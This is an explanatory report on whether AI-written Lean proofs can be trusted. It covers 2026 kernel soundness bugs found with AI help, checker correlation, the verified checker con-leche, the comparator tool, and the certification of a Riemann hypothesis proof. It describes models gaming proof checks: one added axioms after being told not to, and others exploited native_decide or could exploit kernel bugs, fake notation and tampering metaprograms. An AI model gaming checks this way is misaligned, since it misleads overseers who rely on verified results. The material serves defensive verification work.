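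Experience with HACL*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux, suggests how much this can help. It has about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source code, and 1,800 lines of unverified C. According to Bhargavan, most of the bugs found over nine years were in those 1,800 lines, and two were in the specifications. Bhargavan helped to build HACL* and so is not an independent source, but the results from lean-zip and CompCert fit the same pattern.

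Developers can also shrink the unproved part by verifying machine code, as in the proofs for the 123 libraries and for Signal's encryption. These proofs still rely on a formal model of the processor, and only tests on real chips can show whether that model is accurate.

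## Can the proof checker itself be wrong or be tricked?

Yes, a proof checker is a program, and in 2026 people repeatedly got Lean and Rocq to accept proofs of false statements, usually with a language model's help. A flaw that allows this is called a soundness bug, and one is enough to undermine everything the checker guarantees, at least until its developers fix it.

### From one false theorem to all of them

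A bug in most software spoils only some results, but a bug in a proof checker can undermine all of them. Suppose a checker accepts a proof that 0 = 1. For any two numbers a and b, multiplying both sides by b − a gives 0 = b − a, and adding a to both sides gives a = b. Every number then equals every other number, so any claim about arithmetic has a proof.

The same thing happens with statements that have nothing to do with numbers. Lean has a built-in statement, `False`, that should have no proof, and it accepts this theorem:

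```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

Anyone who has a proof `h` of `False` can use it to prove any statement P, including the Riemann hypothesis, its negation, or the claim that an encryption library never reveals a key.

A soundness bug invalidates only the existing proofs that depend on it, and anyone can test a proof by running it through the repaired checker. Lean 4.35.0 fixes the kernel flaws found in July 2026 and still accepts all of Mathlib, according to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers.

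### Three ways to get a false theorem accepted

The kernel may have a flaw that makes it accept an invalid proof object. Rechecking the proof in isolation or on another computer does not help if the same kernel checks the same object. Only a checker without the flaw will reject it.

Code running in the same process as the kernel may also tamper with it. Lean users can write metaprograms, which run while Lean builds a project and generate parts of it (every tactic is one). Because metaprograms share the kernel's memory, a malicious one could alter the kernel's records without giving it a proof to check. Sebastian Ullrich wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive in 2023 that this arrangement is "inherently problematic for absolute soundness". The remedy is to export the finished proof to a file that contains no runnable code, then check that file with a separate program.

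A proof may rely on compiled computation outside the kernel. Proving some theorems requires a long calculation, such as testing whether a large number is prime. The kernel can do this itself, but slowly, because it works through the logical definitions one step at a time. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. If the compiled code gives a wrong answer, the axiom is false. The kernel has made no mistake in that case, and `#print axioms` lists the extra axiom.

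### What people found in 2026

In March, a search with Claude's help found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. That result was good news for Lean but couldn't rule out flaws in its kernel, and by the end of July people had found two.

Patrick Hulin found one of the two flaws with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram running in the kernel's own process. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways, so the flaw gave an attacker nothing new. The other flaw was more serious because it worked even on an exported proof.

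| Date | Who found it | Could it make the kernel accept a false theorem? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, but only with malicious code in the same process | Release of 22 July |
| July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance; Kiran Gopinathan isolated the cause | Yes, even in an exported proof | One hour after the report of 28 July |
| September | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | No, the false proof needed an extra axiom | Partly within about three hours, fully after five days |

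Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with a model specialised in cybersecurity and found more bugs, which led to six fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of the six as fixing soundness problems and a fourth as possibly fixing one. Only one of these problems affected people who recheck exported proofs in isolation with the official kernel.

The September bug was an error in compiled computation. Trail of Bits, a security company, found it while trying out a new code-review method. For some basic functions, Lean has both a logical definition for use in proofs and faster machine code for running the function. One of these functions extracts part of a text. When asked for a single byte at an enormously distant position, the logical definition correctly returns nothing, but the compiled version returned the entire text. Together, the two results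 could be used to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be derived from that contradiction.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by Trail of Bits, uses this contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's editor showed its usual blue check marks, but the list of axioms showed the problem, because it contained one from `native_decide` in addition to Lean's three standard ones. Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a kernel flaw, but anyone who looked only at the check marks would have missed it.

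### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is easy to explain, but no one has proved it in nearly a century. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier looked for bugs in lean-zip, reduced the trick to a short proof of `False` and reported it.

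The mistake was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data that its author defines by listing the ways to build it. It is nested if the type appears inside another one, as here:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree is a node with a list of smaller trees, so `Tree` appears inside `List`. The kernel replaces the list with a special-purpose type and then treats the two definitions as a pair. During the replacement, some unused arguments could disappear before the kernel had checked them. Lean's ordinary front end does check them, so a mathematician writing normal Lean would never have run into the problem, but a metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel.

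De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, calls this an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory. However, the theory of nested inductive types, the feature involved, was already a known gap. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), they were one of the additions to Lean 4 that prevented a 2019 soundness proof from applying directly.

nanoda had made the check that the official kernel missed. But it had an unrelated bug of its own, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had fixed a week before the Lean report. Kumar's proof placed an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in exactly the spot that Lean's kernel never looked at. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

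### Why two checkers can fail together

The chance that two proof checkers both accept an invalid proof is the product of their error rates only if an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. If each wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will accept one invalid proof in a million. But if a tenth of the invalid proofs that get past the first checker also get past the second, both will accept one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

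Checkers for the same language can easily share errors. For example, lean4lean is written in a different programming language from the official kernel, but its design is taken directly from the kernel's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of the kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". lean4lean did have the Collatz bug.

People who write a checker from scratch can also make the same mistake, because they find the same rule confusing. The Arena's results from late November show this. It ran 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs, and nine checkers accepted at least one. They accepted invalid proofs 29 times in total, so the average invalid proof got past 0.3 checkers. But one proof got past six checkers, which were written in five different languages. Some of the six are variants of the same program, which accounts for only part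 of the overlap.

Even checkers with independent errors offer much less protection against a deliberate search for joint flaws than against honest mistakes. The figure of one in a million describes invalid proofs that arise by accident. A program that makes a million independent attempts at those odds has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and it can make more attempts by running on more computers. Someone who already knows a flaw in each checker can build a single proof that uses both, as in the Collatz case, where the two flaws were unrelated.

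Using multiple checkers still offers some protection. A searcher has to find a flaw in the current version of every checker the reader might use, then exploit all those flaws in one proof. De Moura points out that the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations, one of which was already out of date.

### Do models cheat like this unprompted?

If a model came across a soundness bug during reinforcement learning, the reward for accepted proofs would make it more likely to use the bug again. Models have already taken easier shortcuts, as in Tan's training runs and the Vero benchmark. It is therefore reasonable to worry that a model might exploit the checker itself, but showing that this happens would require separate evidence.

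Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) on 3 December that the concern about agents exploiting bugs in Lean was still theoretical. Breitner had not seen any agent try to do this unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts in which a person made it look as if an agent had tried on its own.

De Moura's comment on the Collatz bug, quoted in the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), sounds more alarming: "This is going to keep happening." He said this because AI systems are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels. The two statements are compatible. De Moura was talking about what models can do, and people will keep asking them to do it, whether to improve Lean, to get attention or to pass off a false result.

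The Collatz proof doesn't settle the question either. De Moura reports that Kumar had AI assistance but doesn't say what Kumar asked the model to do. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the proof appeared just after the nanoda bug became public, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner's alternative explanation was that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available.

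Breitner follows Lean's checkers about as closely as anyone, so the absence of known cases is informative, but it is weaker evidence about proofs that nobody has rechecked. In a project with millions of lines, an exploit could go unnoticed until someone rechecked the project with a repaired checker. In The Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, regardless of what the model was trying to do. This is a sensible default, because rechecking a proof is far easier than working out why a model wrote it.

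### More checkers

After the Collatz case, some users suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could build such a proof. De Moura rejected the idea. An attacker could write Lean's compiled files directly, without using the front end, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions whatever their source. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, instead added more checks to the kernel and supported people writing other checkers.

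Breitner had already announced the Lean Kernel Arena in January (Zulip Chat Archive, *Lean Kernel Arena*, 2026). Anyone can submit a checker, which the Arena runs on both valid and invalid proofs. It ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it does not support. The collection now includes tests based on the Collatz bug, so anyone who submits a new checker will quickly find out if it has the same bug.

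The 36 entries include programs written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. Several are different builds of one program, so the entries are not 36 independent checkers. Of the 36, 27 accepted none of the 97 known invalid proofs. The test is limited because a checker that rejects all 97 could still accept an invalid proof that nobody has thought of.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle constructs recursive data types and recursive functions from a few basic principles, and this work happens outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot cause a contradiction. Lean and Rocq build such features into the kernel, and several of their soundness bugs have come from them. Paulson admits that constructing everything from first principles is extremely tedious, and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.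 For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends the smaller systems HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

Paulson also considers stored proof objects a waste of memory, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. But two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam had found in the official kernel. Those mistakes came from a deliberate search, so nanoda did not catch a false theorem that was already in use, though it would have caught one that relied on them. Proof objects do use a lot of memory, and the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up 61.6 gigabytes. However, the export lets people who distrust Lean's kernel check the proof with a program they wrote themselves.

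Paulson's argument about kernel size is harder to answer, and Lean's developers seem to accept part of it. They are simplifying Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write, and Arthur Adjedj is working on smaller kernels.

### con-leche

Testing and extra checkers make a soundness bug less likely but cannot rule one out. Breitner considered the real solution to be verified checkers, which are proven never to accept a proof of a false statement. Mario Carneiro had been working on this for years with lean4lean, but in August his verification did not yet cover inductive types, the part with the Collatz bug. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the bug when he reached that part.

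Breitner did not want to wait, and on 30 July he asked Claude for something less ambitious, a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in set theory. For instance, if it simplified one expression to another, it would also have to prove that both described the same set. The program might contain bugs, but each proof it accepted would come with its own justification. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but constructing the justifications every time made it too slow for practical use.

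con-leche avoids this cost because its proof covers the checking program once and for all. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof in Lean, under Breitner's close supervision. In October, de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced that it was part of Lean's standard distribution. It checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, with fewer instructions than the official kernel.

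The proof works by giving everything in Lean a meaning in set theory. In outline:

1. Each type corresponds to a set. The type of natural numbers, for example, corresponds to the set 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. Each value of a type corresponds to an element of that set. Proofs are values too, so a proof of a statement corresponds to an element of the statement's set.
3. `False` corresponds to the empty set.
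4. Whatever con-leche accepts can be interpreted in this way. This is the difficult part, because it has to cover every rule that the checker applies.
5. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have an element, which is impossible.

The argument covers both the program and the logic it implements. Even if Lean's rules contained a contradiction, con-leche could not accept a proof that exploited it.

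### What con-leche's proof still assumes

The proof assumes that the set theory is free of contradictions. The usual set theory, ZFC, is not quite enough for Lean. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) reports that earlier work showed Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC remains consistent when infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals are added. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Set theorists have studied them for many decades without finding a contradiction. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency.

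Bresolin and Mamino also proved that Lean and this extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Mathematicians can express the Riemann hypothesis as such a statement, so someone who accepts the set theory has no separate reason to distrust Lean's logic on that question.

Relying on con-leche's soundness proof is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked it, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The risk seems small, because the Arena uses an export of the con-leche project as one of its tests, and nanoda and most of the other checkers accept that export, which presumably includes the soundness proof.

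People also have to check that the soundness theorem means what they think it does, as with any other formal statement. A wrong definition of "accepts" could make the theorem true but useless.

The proof covers con-leche's source code, but users run a compiled program. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime, such as the buffer overflow that Gopinathan's agent found, could still produce a wrong answer. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime. To get past both checkers, a false proof would have to trigger matching bugs in each, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

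A sound checker can still fail to accept a valid proof, because soundness only requires that it never accept an invalid one. In the Arena's tests, con-leche declined 6 of the 150 valid proofs. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 also declined the Riemann hypothesis proof, because it contains a kind of inductive type that they did not support. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that this was not a rejection. A newer version of con-leche that supported the type accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. nanoda also accepted the proof, in nearly 28 minutes on 80 threads.

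By the next day, con-ron, Lean's official kernel and several checkers by other people had also accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran these checks on an exported file with no runnable code, so nothing in Alpöge's code could have tampered with them. A false proof would have had to pass all these programs, including two with proofs of soundness.

Larger projects will be harder to check this way. One Lean repository already has more than 50 million lines, and some users have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura acknowledges that the current method for external checkers does not scale that far. The Lean FRO is working on a more compact export format and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

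## How can an outsider check an AI-written proof?

In a post on Xena on 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions that a reader should be able to answer before believing that a Lean repository proves what its author claims. The post applies to any Lean code but is mainly about AI-generated code. Only the question about the statement's meaning requires a mathematician, since the other three can mostly be answered with the right software and a large enough computer.

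| Question | Who can answer it | Tool | What a good answer rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | Someone who knows both Lean and the subject | None, apart from reading | A correct proof of the wrong theorem |
| Does the code compile? | Anyone with enough memory | `lake build`, in isolation | Missing files and steps that Lean cannot follow |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Anyone with a trusted copy of the statement | `#print axioms` and comparator | Redefined words, hidden gaps, extra axioms |
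| Does the proof avoid exploiting a kernel bug? | Anyone with the exported proof | Several independent checkers | A flaw in one checker, but not a flaw they all share |

### A fake proof that compiles

A file can compile without errors and still prove nothing interesting:

```
import Mathlib

notation "RiemannHypothesis" => True

theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := trivial

#print axioms rh
```

Mathlib already has a definition called `RiemannHypothesis`. The `notation` line makes Lean parse that word as `True`, a statement with an immediate proof. Lean accepts the theorem, and the last line correctly reports that `rh` depends on no axioms. The trick is obvious in a file this short, but in a large project the `notation` line could be in any of the thousands of files the main one imports.

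Listing the axioms a proof depends on catches other problems. For a typical theorem that builds on Mathlib, `#print axioms` lists the three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. According to the Lean Language Reference, `sorryAx` comes from an unfinished proof, and a name containing `_native` comes from compiled computation. Any other name is an assumption that somebody added, and the proof relies on that assumption being true.

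In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, Patel (2025) reported that of 234 Claude Opus 4.5 solutions that compiled without `sorry`, 203 passed SafeVerify, a tool that checks the statement and the axioms. Most of the failures came from `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code. Some uses were innocuous, such as computing that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. But in a Putnam competition problem about counting pairs of subsets of the numbers 1 to 10, Claude had the computer go through all of the roughly one million pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also occasionally added axioms after Patel had told it not to.

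These models are a year old, so the figures are weak evidence of how current ones behave. Jason Rute pointed out in the same discussion that the stricter tools sometimes reject a good proof because of a trivial difference in how the two files are written.

### Building a stranger's code

Lean runs parts of a project while building it, and those parts can do anything that an ordinary program can. They could delete the reader's files, or edit the reader's own copy of the theorem statement so that it matches the submitted one in a later comparison. According to the manual for Lean's *Comparator*, its results are therefore guaranteed only if the reader has never compiled the submitted code before. This rule is easy to break, because people naturally check whether a downloaded project builds.

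The remedy is a sandbox, which lets the code run but limits what it can change. Comparator's sandbox lets a submission read the whole disk but write almost nowhere outside the project's build folder. This sandbox has a known weakness that a future version of Linux will fix, and the manual's recommended command includes a guard against it.

Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, but the computer quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard told the company that it was impossible to say anything about the proof until the code compiled. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the build succeeded. Using a company's hardware to check its own claim is a little awkward, but anyone with a similar machine can repeat the build.

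A failed build is weak evidence against a theorem. The computer may not be powerful enough, or the reader may have a different version of Lean from the author. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by AI models applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Two of the files no longer compiled under the latest release, but both worked again after small repairs that left the statements unchanged.

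### How comparator matches the statement

To use comparator, the reader starts with a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves out the proof:

```
import Mathlib

theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := by
  sorry
```

The author of the proof supplies a solution file with a theorem of the same name. Comparator then does the following:

1. It builds both files in the sandbox and exports each one as plain data, which cannot run any code.
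2. It compares the two statements, together with every definition they use, directly or indirectly.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the reader has permitted.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel. With the option `--paranoid`, it also uses the other checkers that come with Lean.

The fake proof above fails at step 2. Both files use the name `RiemannHypothesis`, but in the exported data one theorem is about the zeta function and the other is just `True`.

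Lean also has a simpler command, `lake check`, which de Moura announced in October. It exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox, which users can turn off with `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`. The command can confirm that the proofs are valid, but not that they prove what the reader wanted, because it doesn't use a challenge file. Its `--paranoid` mode includes a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, whereas the normal version might return a wrong answer.

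Comparator is less reliable when the challenge leaves part of the question open. Suppose someone wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, and writes:

```
def answer : Prop := sorry

theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := sorry
```

The solver is meant to define `answer` as `True` or `False`, but a submission can define it as `RiemannHypothesis` and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, and comparator will accept it. According to its manual, a person or another tool must always check definitions that the solver fills in.

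### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The day after Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities published their certification, which works through Buzzard's four questions in order.

The formal statement was already in Mathlib. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
  (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so the statement would be false without the exception for negative even numbers.

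Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts the history of the exception for 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version assigns an arbitrary one there. When David Loeffler first announced a formal statement, it did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. The value is about −0.977, so the exception makes no difference, but the episode shows the kind of scrutiny this line had received.

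Dozens of people compiled the code to check the build, and all got the same exported file. Sutherland had compiled every file without an error by late afternoon (UTC) on the day of the announcement. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib the code used was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function.

A community member's challenge file, which imports only Mathlib, then served as the trusted statement. Two separately written tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, showed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly. The theorem depends only on the three standard axioms. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof.

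Claude helped write the proof, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run their checks. The model only started the checking programs and collected their output, so the verdict did not depend on its judgement. Both mathematicians published their logs, and dozens of other people built the same code.

### Why this case was easier than most

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make Alpöge's proof work. Loeffler and Stoll had also used the surrounding definitions to prove a well-known theorem of Dirichlet about primes, which would probably have failed if the definitions were badly wrong. Experts had already checked the one line that a reader in November 2026 needed to check.

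Some statements in the same release were newer. Three of its five main theorems concern Dirichlet L-functions, and their wording was written for Alpöge's release. They use Mathlib's definitions and take only a few lines, but a small change in wording can make them false. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. With "at least 0" instead, both would be false, because some of these functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0. The communities' certification mentions only the Riemann hypothesis itself. Rubinstein published a separate explanation of why the other theorems are stated correctly.

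Most new results are further from this ideal. For Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, the challenge file would have to import thousands of lines of AI-written definitions. Comparator could confirm that the proof matches those definitions, but not that the definitions describe the right groups. The Lean Language Reference states that somebody must trust or check everything a challenge file imports.

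Descriptions of results can often be wrong even when the proofs are correct. All six checkers that come with Lean accepted Artificial Wasteland's 26 files, but the site's own review found 13 places where its pages overstated what the files proved. The count is approximate because AI agents did the review.

Fermat's Last Theorem had the opposite problem. Its statement is one line, but few readers own a computer that can build the proof.

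Size is the easier obstacle to remove, because only one person has to compile the proof. Sutherland put the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis online, so others can recheck it without compiling anything. They do not have to trust Sutherland's export, because the checkers examine every step in it and comparator checks its theorem against the challenge. They still need about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space, or about 50 GB of memory to use con-leche alone.

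A shorter proof also helps. The compact version that Sernau's team released five days later has 794 files. Rubinstein ran comparator on it in `--paranoid` mode, and after five hours all six checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein ran this check without the sandbox because the university's computers did not allow it, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

The work of reading definitions can be shared too, if the definitions go into Mathlib and its reviewers approve them. This process takes much longer than uploading a file.

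### Is a proof a cheap reason to trust an AI?

Some people who work on AI safety hope that proofs could solve the more general problem of using a model's work without knowing whether the model is mistaken or dishonest. A user could require the model to supply a proof with its work and check the proof on an ordinary laptop, without having to read the work or trust the model.

Proof assistants were built for honest users, which was a good objection to this at the start of 2026. A model under pressure to produce an accepted proof might add an axiom, change the notation, tamper with the checker while the project builds, or exploit a kernel bug. But these were mostly faults in the tools, not limits on what a proof can do, and Lean's developers have since dealt with many of them. The Lean Language Reference now recommends comparator for proofs from "unaligned AI", prize competitions and proof markets.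 A reader who follows that advice still assumes that the sandbox and comparator work correctly and that no single flaw affects every checker, but these assumptions are much weaker than trusting the model.

The statement is harder to check than the proof. If a model writes both, it may produce a statement that is easy to prove, with or without any intent to deceive. A sensible precaution is for a person to write the main statement with as little AI help as possible. People also make mistakes, but their mistakes don't systematically make the statement easier to prove.

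Checking is harder for software. A model that struggles to verify a complicated program may write a simpler one and verify that instead, although the bugs were probably in the complicated parts. Comparator can detect the substitution only if the challenge file contains the original program, and even then someone has to check that the formal version matches it. For Signal's encryption library, the part that people have to trust is 26,000 lines long. A proof about the library may be well worth having, but an outsider can't check it as easily as a proof of the one-line Riemann statement.

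Most people will not run any of these checks themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". The description also fits anyone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Sutherland and Rubinstein reported that the checks passed. Their authority is unusually safe to rely on, though, because they published the files and commands, and anyone with a large enough computer could show it if they were wrong. Friedman also holds that mathematicians do not know a result is true until they have studied it and convinced themselves, a standard that rechecking cannot meet.

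## Does it matter that nobody reads the proofs?

Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or all 180 million lines of Rocq proofs about open-source libraries. In 1979, three computer scientists argued that a proof about a program is worthless if people can't read it, even if every step is correct. Two of them have now extended the argument to AI-written mathematics.

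### The 1979 argument

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A published proof is not enough to establish a theorem, because many published proofs are wrong. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for 11 years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced proofs of contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group backed down only after a third group proved the American result by a different method.

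On this account, people come to trust a proof by explaining, checking and using it. Its author explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, and reconsiders it if they are unconvinced. Referees read the written version. Other mathematicians then put the idea in their own words, generalise it and use it in their own work, and each use is another chance to find a mistake. When Paul Cohen introduced the technique of forcing in the 1960s, hardly anyone understood it. Others connected it with algebra and with more familiar logic, and by 1979 graduate students in set theory were routinely learning it.

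A proof about a program gets none of this attention, because it is long and shallow and contains nothing another programmer would want to borrow. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the 20,000 lines, so the programmer has to trust the verdict without checking the proof.

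Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied in a *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but treated verification's most naive supporters as typical. Forty years on, when Harry Lewis chose it for a book of classic papers, a colleague still objected to its "polemical overreach", according to Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*

The usual reply is that people read proofs largely to find mistakes, and a small proof checker does this better because it examines every step, however tedious the proof.

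### Which parts of the argument survive?

In August 2026 Gavran went through six arguments from the paper:

| Argument from 1979 | Gavran's verdict |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians trust proofs because of a social process | True, but never a reason to abandon verification |
| Specifications are unreliable | Partly true, because turning a vague requirement into a precise one is still error-prone |
| Fully automatic verification is out of reach | Plausible in 1979, but language models are quickly changing this |
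| A "VERIFIED" stamp would make programmers careless and unable to modify their programs | Wrong, because it assumes the worst about engineers and their tools |
| Real systems are too messy to specify | Partly true, though the effort is worthwhile for critical systems |
| Reliability takes more than verification | True, and the paper's strongest point |

Language models have weakened the argument about automation the most. De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier would never accept a large real program, because anything that big and complicated has faults. They were right about the faults, but a model can repair a fault and try the verifier again. Some of the open-source library programs passed only after Claude had patched them.

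I think Gavran dismisses two of the objections too quickly. One is that checking a program against a specification is informative only if the two were written independently, but in practice programmers keep adjusting each to fit the other. Gavran answers that when they conflict, a person decides which to change. But if a model reads a faulty program and then writes the specification, both may contain the same fault. A person would then have no conflict to notice, so language models have made this objection stronger.

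The other worry is that relying on verification makes people careless. The 1979 paper quotes the designers of Euclid, a language made for verification, who left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected every program to be verified. Engineers can certainly be more careful than that, but the worry has some basis. Cryspen's status page listed a module as fully verified while the company's build was skipping its proof.

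Gavran's verdicts also depend on what a reader was supposed to contribute. Reading a proof used to give people confidence that the result was true, an understanding of why, and the ability to change or reuse the work. A proof checker provides some of these much better than others.

### Confidence

DeMillo and Lipton restated the 1979 argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), two days before the Riemann proof appeared. They call OpenAI's 722 papers "industrial pollution", because models can now produce arguments at almost no cost while people have limited attention to give them. They argue that Lean doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the model that wrote it, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel.

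The kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so the model does not belong on that list. The rest of the list is reasonable, and the soundness bugs of summer 2026 were real. But DeMillo and Lipton misread some of the evidence. They attribute nanoda's failure on the Collatz proof to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, although the two programs had unrelated bugs. They also cite the papers OpenAI withdrew as evidence against automated proof. None of those papers had Lean code, so they are better evidence for using a checker.

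DeMillo and Lipton also fear that one undetected flaw in a shared library could spread to everything built on it. This is possible, but such a flaw is easier to deal with in Lean than in print. Once developers have repaired a checker, it can recheck all of Mathlib in minutes, whereas nobody can reread every paper that relies on a faulty lemma.

On 20 November, the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. The problems may be repairable, and one draft shows little about human proofs in general. Still, months of expert reading had not settled whether Masullo's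 proof was correct, while the Lean community certified Alpöge's proof in a day.

Referees spent years checking Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, but could not fully certify it. Hales then led a project to formalise the proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability. A reader who shares those priorities has good reason to prefer a formal proof.

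The social process continues too, but people now apply it to the checker. They read Lean's kernel, argue about its design, try to break it and write competing versions, much as mathematicians once did with an important proof. This takes a lot of attention, but the results apply to every proof the kernel checks.

The case for a checker is even stronger for software. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, describes theorems about the correctness of systems as shallow but broad, with many tedious steps. De Millo and colleagues considered this the main fault of such proofs, but it also makes them suitable for machines. Helwer thinks it matters little that an automatically generated proof is incomprehensible if you trust the proof system.

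Readers also improve definitions, which a checker cannot do. Under Euler's formula, a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. DeMillo and Lipton point out that a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took another hundred years to work out which solids to exclude. If the definition had included picture frames, Lean would have rejected any proof of the formula because the formula would have been false, but people would still have had to decide which definition was worth using.

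### Understanding

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results announced on 20 November by how well people had "digested" them:

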